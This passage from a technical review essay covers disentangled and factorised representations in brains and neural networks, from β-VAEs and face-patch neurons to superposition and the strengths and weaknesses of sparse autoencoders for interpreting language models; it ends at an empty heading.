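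Evidence for the second mechanism includes experiments on dopamine in the medial prefrontal cortex. More dopamine strengthened signals about unpleasant events, such as an air puff or a shock, in neurons that project to the periaqueductal gray, a region of the brainstem. It did not strengthen those neurons' reward signals, and it suppressed activity in neurons that project to the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation. Dopamine can change which information leaves the prefrontal cortex, but these experiments do not show that it determines which variables the neurons mix.

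## The case for factorised representations

Some machine-learning researchers explicitly train models to learn a factorised code, in which each variable has its own direction. They assume that data such as photographs arise from a fairly small number of independent causes, and they think learning should recover those causes and represent each one separately.

Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, gave an influential statement of this position. Like the connectionists, they favoured distributed codes and wanted learned features to replace designed ones. They also wanted the code to "disentangle" the factors of variation in the data. A photograph, for example, depends on light sources, object shapes and surface materials. These interact, so a shadow can look like the edge of an object. A disentangled code would represent light, shape and material separately.

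Separating factors differs from making a code insensitive to whatever does not matter. A network that only has to recognise objects can discard information about lighting, but another task might need it. Bengio and his co-authors therefore advised separating as many factors as possible and discarding as little information as possible. In *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013), Bengio added that a later task should ideally need only a linear readout from a few elements of the code. This requirement applies to the individual units as well as the geometry. Neurons A and B in the colour-and-shape example meet the geometric part, but reading colour from them takes both neurons, and in a thoroughly rotated code with hundreds of units it could take all of them.

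Bengio and colleagues had no training objective that would produce such a code, and said so.

### The β-VAE

In 2017 Irina Higgins and colleagues at DeepMind proposed one, the β-VAE. It modifies the variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two networks. The encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, the latent units, and the decoder tries to rebuild the image from them. For each latent unit the encoder gives a mean *μ* and a standard deviation *σ*, and the decoder receives a random value drawn from the corresponding bell curve. Training maximises

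E[log *p*(*x*|*z*)] − *β* *D*(*q*(*z*|*x*) ‖ *p*(*z*))

where *x* is the image and *z* the list of latent values. The first term is the log probability that the decoder gives to the original image, averaged over the random draws, so it rewards accurate reconstruction. The second term penalises the difference between the encoder's bell curves, *q*(*z*|*x*), and a fixed reference, *p*(*z*), in which all units are independent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For one unit, this difference (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is

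½(*μ*² + *σ*² − 1 − ln *σ*²)

A unit that carries no information about the image has *μ* = 0 and *σ* = 1 for every image, and its penalty is zero. A unit with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has a penalty of 0.82 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and reducing the standard deviation to 0.1 raises the penalty to 2.31 nats. The training objective therefore penalises information about the image, and *β* sets the weight of the penalty, which is 1 in an ordinary VAE.

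Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, tried to explain why a high *β* should separate the causes. Noise sometimes makes the decoder confuse images whose codes are close together. These mistakes add least to the reconstruction error when the images look alike, so training favours placing similar images close together. On pictures of a blob in different positions, an ordinary VAE spread the two coordinates over four units, and small changes in a unit sometimes made the blob jump. With *β* = 150, the network used two units, and the blob moved smoothly.

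A smooth code stays smooth when rotated, so smoothness does not explain why the units should line up with the causes. Burgess and colleagues suggested that some causes matter more to the reconstruction than others, so the network has to record them more precisely. Suppose one cause can tolerate noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and another can tolerate 0.5. If each has its own unit, the encoder can set the two noise levels separately. If the units are at 45 degrees to the causes, noise from both units affects both causes, so both units must keep their noise to 0.1, which requires about 1.5 nats more. The encoder cannot avoid this, because the noise in each unit is independent of the noise in the others. But if both causes need the same precision, the two arrangements need the same number of nats, and the encoder has no reason of this kind to align its units with the causes.

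To test the idea, the researchers gave a simplified model the true position, size, shape and rotation of small white figures, and gradually increased the amount of information it could pass on. At 3.1 nats, its reconstructions captured only position. They also captured size by 7.3 nats, shape by 15.4 and rotation by 23.8. The causes clearly differ in importance, at least for these images. But the model received them already separated, so the experiment did not test whether a network would find them.

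A high *β* also makes reconstructions worse, because less information gets through. To address this, Burgess and colleagues raised the permitted amount of information during training, so that the network could learn one factor at a time.

### Why a rotation defeats unsupervised learning

No method, including the β-VAE, can recover the causes from the data alone. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) for any set of two or more independent hidden variables with a probability density. For any such set *z*, infinitely many reversible functions *f* give *f*(*z*) exactly the same distribution as *z*, even though every component of *f*(*z*) depends on every component of *z*.

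The simplest case has two independent variables, *z*₁ and *z*₂, that each follow the standard bell curve. Their joint density depends only on *z*₁² + *z*₂², the squared distance from the centre, so rotation leaves it unchanged. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees therefore gives two new variables, (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2 and (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/√2, that are also independent and follow the same curve. Suppose one program generates images from the original variables, and another starts from the rotated ones, undoes the rotation and then generates images in the same way. Both programs produce the same images equally often. A code that is disentangled for one program is entangled for the other, and a learner that sees only the images cannot tell which program made them.

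For variables with other distributions, the proof converts each value to the value at the same percentile of a bell curve, applies the rotation, and then converts back. For two variables spread evenly between 0 and 1, the point (0.84, 0.50) becomes (1, 0) on the bell curves, (0.71, 0.71) after the rotation, and (0.76, 0.76) after converting back. If the first variable falls to 0.50 and the second doesn't change, the final point moves to (0.50, 0.50), so a change in one variable changes both coordinates.

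Statisticians have long known how to separate independent variables that have been mixed by addition, provided that the variables do not follow bell curves. The theorem still applies to programs that draw images, because they can be nonlinear and so can include the conversions between codes. Under the theorem, disentangling can succeed in practice, but only if the method has a built-in preference among the possible codes that happens to suit the data. The independent noise in the β-VAE's units provides one such preference.

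Locatello and colleagues then measured how well the existing preferences worked. They trained six variants of the VAE, including the β-VAE, on seven image collections with known causes. They used six penalty strengths for each variant and 50 random starting points for each strength, which made 12,600 networks in total. They scored the networks on six published measures of disentanglement. One of these, the mutual information gap, compares how much information the most informative and second most informative units carry about a cause.

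The choice of variant explained only 37% of the differences in scores on average. The variant and the penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random starting point. A good run with a poor setting often scored higher than a bad run with a good setting. Measures that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, did not reliably identify the good runs. Finding a good setting on one labelled collection and using it on another did not help much either. A model chosen this way did at least as well as a randomly chosen one in 59.3% of trials, and in 54.9% if the measure of disentanglement also changed.

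Most of the methods also did not work quite as intended. They made the random values that the decoder receives nearly uncorrelated, but the means, which researchers normally use as the representation, remained correlated. The scores are also open to question, since the longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), reports that the measures do not always agree on what counts as disentangled.

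The experiment tested one network design, mostly on synthetic images that each had a few independent causes. Another design might have done better. But these methods assume independent causes, so the unreliable results are more worrying than they would have been on ordinary photographs. The study also found no clear sign that disentangled codes make later tasks easier to learn.

### Ways around the theorem

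Locatello and colleagues advised researchers to state their assumptions openly and to use more information than single, unrelated images provide. Pairs of images can supply it. Between two successive frames of a video, for example, an object may move while its colour and the lighting stay the same. If only one cause has changed, the correct code changes in only one unit, whereas a rotated code changes in several. A learner that looks for codes in which few units change can therefore reject the rotated code. Locatello and other colleagues developed this approach in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020). They showed that a learner need not know which causes the two images share, and that such pairs were enough to learn disentangled codes reliably on several standard datasets.

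Assumptions about how the causes produce the data can also help. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) mentions a result by Horan and colleagues that requires "local isometry", meaning roughly that small steps of equal size in the hidden variables, in any direction, change the image by equal amounts. This assumption excludes the percentile trick, which stretches some parts of the space more than others. It still allows a plain rotation, but statistical methods can detect that if the variables do not follow bell curves.

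More recent theory starts from networks trained to classify. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) builds on a theorem by Reizinger and colleagues about a network that feeds a linear classifier. Under the theorem, the network's representation is a linear function of the hidden variables if the data fall into clusters of a certain kind and training reaches the best possible score. Training on class labels then removes the nonlinear distortions, although every unit may still respond to a mixture of the variables.

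Klindt and colleagues propose to undo that mixing with sparse coding, the method that Olshausen and Field applied to images. If at most one of two variables is active at a time, the data points form a cross along the true axes. In a code rotated by 45 degrees, every point on the cross except its centre would activate both units, so the sparseness penalty favours the true axes. The two steps do not yet form a single proof, because the theorem about classifiers assumes dense variables that lie on a sphere, with as many units as variables, while sparse coding requires variables that are mostly inactive. Klindt and colleagues list this mismatch among their open problems.

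### Face cells

The strongest evidence for factorised codes in the brain comes from face patches, small regions of the monkey's inferior temporal cortex where most cells respond to faces. Chang and Tsao, in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain* (2017), represented each face with 50 numbers. Half gave the positions of features such as the eyes and the outline of the jaw, and half described the appearance of the skin and features once those positions had been standardised. The researchers showed monkeys 2,000 artificial faces and recorded from 205 cells.

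Each cell had a preferred axis in this 50-dimensional space. Its firing rate rose steadily as faces moved along the axis and hardly changed as they moved at right angles to it. Two faces that looked quite different could therefore produce the same response in a cell if they had the same position on its axis. A grandmother cell, by contrast, should respond most to one individual. Chang and Tsao also used a linear readout to reconstruct recognisable faces from the responses of the 205 cells.

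A cell's axis can run diagonally through the space defined by the face model's 50 numbers. The cell then responds to a linear mix of those numbers, which may not be something a person could name. Whether a cell mixes variables therefore depends on which variables the face model uses. People had designed those variables, and the β-VAE offered a way to learn them instead.

In *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal neurons* (preprint 2020, journal version 2021), Higgins, Chang and colleagues compared β-VAE units with neurons from one face patch. Their preprint uses recordings of 159 neurons in monkeys shown 2,100 photographs of faces. They trained β-VAEs on the same photographs. Many of the resulting units controlled a nameable feature, such as age, hairstyle or smiling, and some neurons tracked individual units. One neuron was sensitive to hair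 thickness, and another to smiling.

To measure the match, the researchers calculated how far a single unit could account for each neuron's responses. They included several comparisons:

- As a ceiling, they matched the neural data with subsets of itself. The β-VAE's scores did not differ reliably from this ceiling (*p* = 0.43).
- They replaced the neurons with artificial ones, each a weighted sum of the real neurons' responses. The scores dropped significantly.
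- They tested other models, including a standard VAE, a network trained to recognise faces, principal components analysis and the hand-designed face model. All of them scored lower than the β-VAE.
- They compared β-VAEs with one another. Those whose units were more disentangled, on a measure that needs no labels, also matched the neurons better.

The artificial neurons are the most informative control for testing whether the axes matter. A reversible recombination, like the rotation that produced neurons A and B, preserves the information available to a linear readout, yet the match became worse. This is evidence that the neurons' own axes are special. Failing to find a difference from the ceiling is weaker evidence, because a real difference can go undetected in a small sample.

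The researchers also used neurons to reconstruct 62 faces that they had left out of training. They predicted the value of each β-VAE unit from the one neuron that matched it best, and passed the values to the decoder. As few as 12 neurons were enough to produce recognisable pictures, while the closest rival models needed twice as many. But these were the best-matching of 159 neurons, so the result does not show how readable a typical neuron is. Another of their measures divides a neuron's highest correlation with any unit by the sum of its correlations with all units, so a neuron that is weakly correlated with one unit and uncorrelated with the rest would score well. Faces may also be an unusually favourable case, since they share a layout and vary in a limited number of ways.

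### Energy and the neurons' axes

If the axes of neurons are special, something must favour them. Whittington and colleagues argued that the reason is energy, together with the fact that firing rates cannot be negative. They considered independent factors *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on, each with a mean of zero, a variance of *σ*² and a range from −*a* to *a*. Each neuron *j* fires at a rate equal to a weighted sum of the factors, with weights *M*ⱼₖ, plus a baseline just large enough to keep the rate from going below zero. If the variances of the neurons' rates add up to a fixed total *C*, the average of the summed squared rates, which serves as the measure of energy, is

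(1 + *a*²/*σ*²)*C* + *a*² Σⱼ Σₖ≠ₗ |*M*ⱼₖ||*M*ⱼₗ|

The first part is the same for every code. The second is zero only if no neuron has weights on two different factors, so the total is lowest when each neuron responds to only one factor. Mixing increases the second part because a mixed neuron needs a baseline high enough for the case where independent factors all take their worst values at once.

A second theorem had the same conclusion for neurons that must reproduce observed data through a linear readout with weights of a fixed total size, when the factors contribute equally and separately to the data. But Jacob Zavatone-Veth found an error in the published proof. In an October 2026 correction, Whittington and colleagues added the assumption that firing rates are linear functions of the factors, and showed that the theorem is false without it.

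The counterexample has four neurons encoding two factors, each distributed uniformly between −1 and 1. The table compares this code with three others. In the "split" codes, one neuron carries the positive part of a quantity and another the negative part, so neither needs a baseline. All four codes use readout weights of the same total size.

| Code | Quantities that the neurons carry | Average energy |
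|---|---|---|
| Pure, linear | *e*₁ and *e*₂, each with a baseline | 1.33 |
| Mixed, linear | *e*₁ + *e*₂ and *e*₁ − *e*₂, each with a baseline | 2.33 |
| Mixed, split (the counterexample) | *e*₁ + *e*₂ and *e*₁ − *e*₂, each split over two neurons | 0.67 |
| Pure, split | *e*₁ and *e*₂, each split over two neurons | 0.67 |

The mixed split code uses half as much energy as the best linear one. Splitting the pure factors in the same way uses exactly as much energy as splitting the mixed ones, so nonlinearity removes the advantage of pure neurons in this example. Real neurons are nonlinear, and the evidence for the theory in nonlinear networks comes from simulations, where neurons were often mixed in early layers and became purer in layers closer to the output.

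The theory could also explain some cell types in the entorhinal cortex, a region that helps animals navigate. Grid cells there fire at regularly spaced locations, and object-vector cells fire at a certain distance and direction from an object. Whittington and colleagues trained a model on environments where objects could be anywhere, and it developed separate groups of units resembling the two types, but only when the units' activity could not be negative.

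Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, found that whether neurons separate factors depends mainly on whether the factors can take their extreme values together. The factors do not have to be independent. Suppose that two uncorrelated variables each range from −1 to 1. Two pure neurons need baselines of 1 each, and the squares add up to 2. If both variables can be −1 at the same time, a neuron that sums them needs a baseline of 2, with a square of 4. But if the sum never falls below −1.2, a baseline of 1.2 is enough. Its square is 1.44, which is less than 2, so mixing is now more efficient.

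The full condition, which also accounts for correlations, is exact for linear codes. In one simulation, removing a single data point at a corner changed the best code from pure to mixed. This sensitivity depends on requiring the code to reproduce every data point perfectly. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed some error, the best code ignored very rare points.

Dorrell and colleagues' version of the theory accounts for a puzzle about grid cells that the original could not fully explain. In experiments by Boccara and colleagues, grid patterns warped towards places where rats found rewards, so the cells mixed location with reward. In similar experiments by Butler and colleagues, the patterns rotated but still signalled only location. Reward depended on location in both cases, but Boccara and colleagues kept the possible reward sites fixed for a whole day. Butler and colleagues also ran sessions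 with rewards at random places, so every combination of reward and location could occur. When Dorrell and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of rooms with fixed and random rewards, the neurons became mixed only when all the rooms had fixed rewards. This matches the experiments well, but the theory explained them after the fact, and predicting the result of a new experiment would be a stronger test.

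The same work suggests that some reported mixing is an illusion. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron came to represent one object. An experimenter who knew about only two of the objects would see the third object's neurons as responding to a mixture of those two. The researchers accept that many entorhinal neurons really are mixed, but an analysis that leaves out a relevant variable will overstate how many.

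### Factorised geometry without pure neurons

A population can be factorised even if every neuron is mixed, as neurons A and B are, and a network can learn such a code by training on many tasks. Johnston and Fusi showed this in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* (2023). Their networks received inputs that combined several hidden variables nonlinearly. Each task was a yes-or-no question that divided the space of hidden variables with a randomly placed flat boundary. Networks trained on very few tasks did not recover the variables. With more tasks than hidden variables, a linear readout trained on one part of the space generalised well to the rest, the kind of test Bernardi and colleagues had used with monkeys. Reinforcement learning, in which the network learns from rewards, gave similar results.

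If two inputs are 18 degrees apart as measured from the centre of the space, a random boundary through the centre separates them one time in ten, so they need the same answer on about 90% of the tasks. Inputs directly opposite each other across the centre need different answers on every task. The answers therefore reveal how the hidden variables arrange the inputs, and a network can give all the answers with linear readouts if its last layer copies that arrangement. This does not conflict with Locatello and colleagues' theorem, because the tasks provide information that the inputs alone do not. But the random boundaries are not aligned with any particular axes, so training does not push individual neurons to be pure.

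This may explain the geometry that Bernardi and colleagues found, in which variables were represented abstractly although few neurons were tuned to a single variable. Animals need to use the same information for many tasks, and a shared, factorised code would serve all of them. But the networks had far more varied tasks than monkeys get in a laboratory.

In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* (*Nature*, 2026), Tafazoli and colleagues tested more directly whether tasks share parts of a code. They trained monkeys on three tasks built from common components. In one, the monkey reported an object's shape by looking in one of two directions. In another, it reported the object's colour using the same two directions, and in the third it reported colour using a different pair. The monkeys had to use feedback to work out which task applied.

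The researchers found that the tasks shared subspaces, or sets of directions in activity space. Both colour tasks used the same subspace for colour, and the tasks with the same eye movements shared one for the response. If the brain learned each task separately, the two colour tasks could have represented colour with different patterns of activity. During a trial, activity appeared first in the relevant sensory subspace and then in the relevant motor subspace. As the monkeys worked out which task they were doing, the corresponding subspaces became more engaged.

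A factorised code predicts this result, and the result suggests how an animal could assemble a new task from parts it already has. However, the monkeys had practised all three tasks extensively, so the recordings do not show that shared subspaces made any task quicker to learn.

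## The view that readable features are spread across neurons

From 2022, a compromise between the older positions dominated research into how language models work. The idea is that a network represents many features that a person could describe, but stores them in overlapping directions, so most neurons take part in several. The features fit Barlow's view, since each has one meaning and few are active at a time, but the neurons fit the view of Hinton and the other connectionists, who expected each item to involve many units and each unit many items. If the idea is correct, inspecting neurons one by one will mislead a researcher, but a method that finds the right directions could still make the network readable.

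### Cats, cars and dogs

The problem first became prominent in image recognition. For *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) spent thousands of hours studying the neurons of InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They could describe many of the neurons, including families of curve detectors in which each neuron responded most strongly to curves at a different angle. Other neurons were polysemantic, including one that fired for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. When the researchers generated images to make this neuron fire as strongly as possible, the images showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, but no sign of a property that cats and cars share.

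Polysemantic neurons make a network's connections hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them could stand for any of 25 relationships.

Olah and colleagues thought they could see how such neurons arise. A neuron in one of the middle layers detected cars by responding to wheels below and windows above. The next layer had no pure car neuron, and the car signal was spread over several neurons that seemed mainly to detect dogs. Because the network had already separated cars from everything else before mixing them in again, the researchers concluded that the mixing was in some sense deliberate. They called it superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. If cars and dogs rarely appear together, a later layer can still distinguish them. The researchers were interpreting the weights and did not test whether sharing saved anything,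 and a 2026 rereading of the same circuit gave a different account.

### Two features in one dimension

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied the idea in networks small enough to understand completely. The input *x* is a list of made-up features. Each is zero with a fixed probability, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a smaller number of dimensions, *h* = *Wx*, and then tries to restore it:

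*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

Each column of *W* is the direction in which the network stores one feature. Multiplying by *W*ᵀ (*W* with its rows and columns swapped) reads each feature back along the same direction. The constants *b* shift the results, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared error, weighting important features more heavily.

The smallest interesting case has two features and one dimension. If *W* = [1, −1] and *b* = 0, the network stores the first feature minus the second. For features that are either on (1) or off (0), the results are:

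| Features present | Stored number | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| First only | 1 | 1, −1 | 1, 0 |
| Second only | −1 | −1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The code fails only when both features are present, because they cancel out. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* calculates when this is tolerable. If each feature is on with probability *p*, independently of the other, both are on with probability *p*². The network misses both features in that case, so its average squared error is 2*p*². It could instead store the first feature perfectly and always output zero for the second, for an average error of *p*. Sharing is better if *p* is below one half. A fairer comparison is with a network that outputs the second feature's average value, which reduces the error to *p*(1 − *p*). Sharing is then better only if *p* is below one third.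 For features that are on 5% of the time, the errors are 0.005 with sharing and 0.0475 without it.

Recovering the features depends on the ReLU, which removes the false reading of −1 in the second and third rows. The best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. The usual linear test would therefore seriously underestimate what one simple nonlinear step can recover.

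Elhage and colleagues then learned *W* through training. In one experiment, a network had five dimensions in which to represent 20 features of decreasing importance. Without the ReLU, it always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. With the ReLU, it did the same when the features were usually active. As the features became active less often, it began to store extra ones, at first in opposite pairs like the one above. Networks also learned to fit three features into two dimensions as a triangle, and five as a pentagon. In the triangle, each feature produces a false reading of −½ on the other two, which the ReLU removes. Neighbours in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart and produce a false reading of about 0.31 on each other, which a negative *b* can suppress. Small changes in sparsity or importance could abruptly change the best arrangement.

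Large networks have much more room for features. Two random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions typically have an overlap (the cosine of the angle between them) of only about 0.03, so the space can hold many more than 1,000 features with little interference between any two. But the errors add up when many features are active. With 100 others active at full strength, the total error in reading one feature would typically be about 0.3 of full strength. Coarse coding has the same weakness when there are too many dots on the square.

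These experiments show that a network will use superposition if it has more useful, sparse features than dimensions, but the researchers supplied the features themselves, so the results do not show that language models meet this condition. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks, and thought the neat geometry might be partly specific to their model.

Superposition is predicted to make networks easier to attack. An attacker can change many overlapping features slightly so that their interference adds up at one output. In the toy model, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also describes experiments in which Stevinson and colleagues gave a small classifier as many dimensions as classes. The overlaps disappeared, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. For larger networks, the evidence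 is indirect and mixed.

### Three terms that are easy to confuse

Polysemanticity is observed in individual neurons, and superposition across a whole layer is one possible explanation for it. An artificial network with neurons like A and B in the colour-and-shape example could look polysemantic without superposition, because the directions for colour and shape do not overlap. Superposition can also occur where single axes have no special meaning, as in word embeddings. Elhage and colleagues prefer to use the word "neurons" only where the network's design makes the axes special, for example by applying a ReLU to each one separately.

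Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found another cause of polysemantic neurons. They trained language models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, yet individual neurons still had several meanings. They explain this with an example of one on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts that word with certainty, but the other three words are equally likely the rest of the time. The average loss is ¾ ln 3, or 0.82 nats. If the neuron fires for both A and B, two words are always equally likely, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Training to predict the next word therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in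 a trained model comes from superposition and how much from causes like this one.

Mixed selectivity, as neuroscientists use the term, has almost the opposite purpose to superposition. Nonlinear mixing spreads a few variables over extra dimensions, whereas superposition squeezes many features into fewer dimensions, so recovering even the original features may take a nonlinear readout. The same survey describes an analysis by Orhan and Ma (2015), who modelled neurons that average their responses to two stimuli. This mixing impaired recovery of each stimulus more than halving the neurons' responsiveness did. They suggested that mixing suits tasks that need some function of the stimuli rather than the stimuli themselves.

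Superposition also complicates the argument that geometry is what matters. If two networks store the same features in directions that overlap differently, the distances between their activity patterns differ. Liu and colleagues calculated that standard similarity measures can give two networks with identical features a lower score than two that share only some features.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

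If a layer has more features than neurons, no rotation of its axes can give each feature an axis of its own. Researchers therefore turned to sparse coding, and in particular to the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of many learned features. An early interim report, Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, tried a very simple version on artificial data with known features. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, developed the method in parallel with Bricken and colleagues. In Bricken and colleagues' version, training works as follows:

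1. The language model reads a large amount of text, and the researchers record the activity *x* of one layer at each token (a word or part of a word).
2. An encoder calculates how active each candidate feature is: *f* = ReLU(*W*ₑ(*x* − *b*_d) + *b*ₑ). There are usually many more candidates than neurons.
3. A decoder gives each candidate a direction *d*ᵢ and adds up the active ones to rebuild the layer's activity: *x̂* = *b*_d + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ *d*ᵢ.
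4. Training adjusts the weights, the directions and the constants *b*ₑ and *b*_d to minimise |*x* − *x̂*|² + *λ* Σᵢ *f*ᵢ.

The two terms in the last step play the same roles as in Olshausen and Field's objective, but here the second is the total activity. In the one-dimensional example, the two features have the directions 1 and −1. A stored value of 0.8 could come from the first feature at 0.8, or from the first at 1 and the second at 0.2. Both reconstruct the value exactly, but the total activity is 0.8 with one feature and 1.2 with two, so training pushes toward the single-feature explanation.

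Their program searched for the best activities for each image, but the encoder calculates them in one step, which makes it practical to train on billions of examples. Bricken and colleagues also worried that a more powerful search might find features that the language model itself could not extract, whereas a one-step encoder has roughly the same abilities as a layer of the model.

The training objective doesn't refer to meaning, so a person or another language model has to look at the passages of text that activate each feature and try to describe what those passages have in common.

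### The first results

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues studied a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons, which was tiny even at the time. They recorded its activity on 8 billion tokens and used the recordings to train autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features, focusing on one with 4,096.

One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature and 98% of those that activated it strongly. Switching the feature off made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. A researcher looking only at neurons would almost certainly have missed this feature. The team checked the 20 examples that most strongly activated each neuron and found Arabic script in only one example, for one neuron. The feature's direction drew on at least 27 neurons, and the neuron that tracked it best responded to a mixture of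 non-English languages.

The researchers had chosen that feature because it was easy to check. To find out how typical it was, one of them rated a sample of 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. Scores above 8 meant the pattern seemed quite interpretable. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, so the rater could not form a hypothesis about the typical neuron. A second model, trained from a different random start, had a closely matching Arabic feature. When the team shuffled the first model's weights, the autoencoder found many features for single tokens but little else that made sense.

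Researchers soon applied autoencoders to much larger language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied autoencoders to the image network that Olah and colleagues had studied. The autoencoders split some of its polysemantic neurons into simpler features and found additional curve detectors that filled gaps in the known families. These detectors are better evidence than features that merely look meaningful, because researchers could predict from the known detectors which others should exist.

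### What the reconstruction loses

An autoencoder's features explain a model only to the extent that they capture what the model uses. To test this, researchers replace a layer's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. Bricken and colleagues reported that their autoencoder with 4,096 features recovered 79% of the layer's contribution to prediction and their largest autoencoder recovered 94.5%.

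*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* argues that such percentages make autoencoders look better than they are, because they compare the autoencoder with a model in which the activity has been set to zero. In an example from the replies, a model's loss is 2, rises to 3 with the autoencoder, and would be 13 with the activity set to zero. The autoencoder has therefore recovered 10 of the 11 points, or 91%. But a language model with a loss of 3 is far weaker than one with a loss of 2, and reaching 3 would take only a small fraction of the training needed to reach 2.

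Bushnaq prefers to ask how much computing power it would take to train a model that performs equally badly. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) give the best-known figure in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. With a dictionary of 16 million features inserted, GPT-4 performed like a model trained with 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4. They also report that the errors are partly predictable from the original activity, so the autoencoder is missing something systematic.

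Defenders accept the numbers but dispute their importance. One reply to Bushnaq argued that an autoencoder can be useful despite a large loss, and that researchers should judge it by how much it helps with practical tasks. This is a reasonable defence of using autoencoders to look for particular features, but not of treating those features as a complete account of a model. As Bushnaq points out, low reconstruction error would not show that the account is complete either, since the original neurons reconstruct the activity perfectly.

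### Good scores without learned features

The evidence that the features are real is also open to question. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on ordinary language models and on copies with randomized weights. A separate language model described each feature, then tried to identify the tokens that activated it from that description. In many settings, the scores were similar for trained and random models. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, the two sets of results overlapped.

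This seems to contradict Bricken and colleagues' test with shuffled weights, but Heap and colleagues found a wider gap in smaller models, which fits the earlier result. They also found a difference that the scores did not reflect. In trained models, features responded to a wider variety of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they represented more abstract things, while in random models features mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. A feature that fires only for the word "file" is easy to describe whether or not the model has learned anything. The average score is therefore unreliable evidence of learning, but many features of trained models may still be genuine.

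Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether autoencoders recover known features. They generated artificial activity from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Some features were much more common than others, as in real models. Four leading designs each accounted for about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, which keeps the same number of features active on every input, recovered 43% but still missed most of the rare ones. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three almost none.

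The same researchers then trained autoencoders on real language models while holding some parts at or near their random starting values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 versus 0.72 on whether single features match known concepts, and 0.73 versus 0.72 on targeted edits to the model's behaviour. The mildest restriction still leaves room for considerable learning, because it requires each direction to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which allows a learned component three quarters as large as the random one. Even so, if standard tests barely separate the two kinds of autoencoder, passing those tests is weak evidence that the learned directions are the ones the model itself uses.

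### Dictionaries that disagree

The features an autoencoder finds also depend on how many its dictionary can hold. A small dictionary may have one feature for cats, while a larger one may have separate features for Siamese cats, Persian cats and Maine Coons. Researchers call this feature splitting. Sharkey and colleagues note that it is debatable whether splitting is a problem, since both descriptions can be accurate. However, a dictionary with one feature for every example would reconstruct all the data without explaining any of it.

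Feature absorption is harder to defend. Suppose a model represents both "begins with E" and "elephant". For the word "elephant", the autoencoder can reduce total activity by activating only the elephant feature, which then also carries the information about the first letter. The other feature comes to mean "begins with E, except for elephant". The sparseness penalty itself produces this error, and a researcher who relied on the feature would unknowingly miss cases.

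The features an autoencoder finds also depend on the text it is trained on. Sharkey and colleagues describe autoencoders trained on general text that had no good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on conversations did. They consider this dependence undesirable in a method that researchers had hoped would find a model's basic units.

Bushnaq doubts that a single dictionary of features has to exist. A model might represent 1,000 animals as combinations of 50 directions for attributes such as size and furriness. Some of its circuits look up facts about elephants and read the elephant direction, while others deal with allergies and read furriness. A dictionary of attributes gives the elephant circuit 50 connections, so it looks hard to interpret, while a dictionary of animals gives the allergy circuit up to 1,000. Including both sets counts the same activity twice, and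 halving every value to compensate makes each one wrong.

One critic replied that the attributes are the true units and that an elephant is just a common combination of them. Bushnaq answered that some circuits still use the elephant direction, so an account that leaves it out will be hard to follow. Neuroscientists have a similar disagreement over how to choose variables, but here researchers may be able to settle it by examining which directions the model's weights read from. Bushnaq recommends starting from the circuits and working back to the features.

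### The method in 2026

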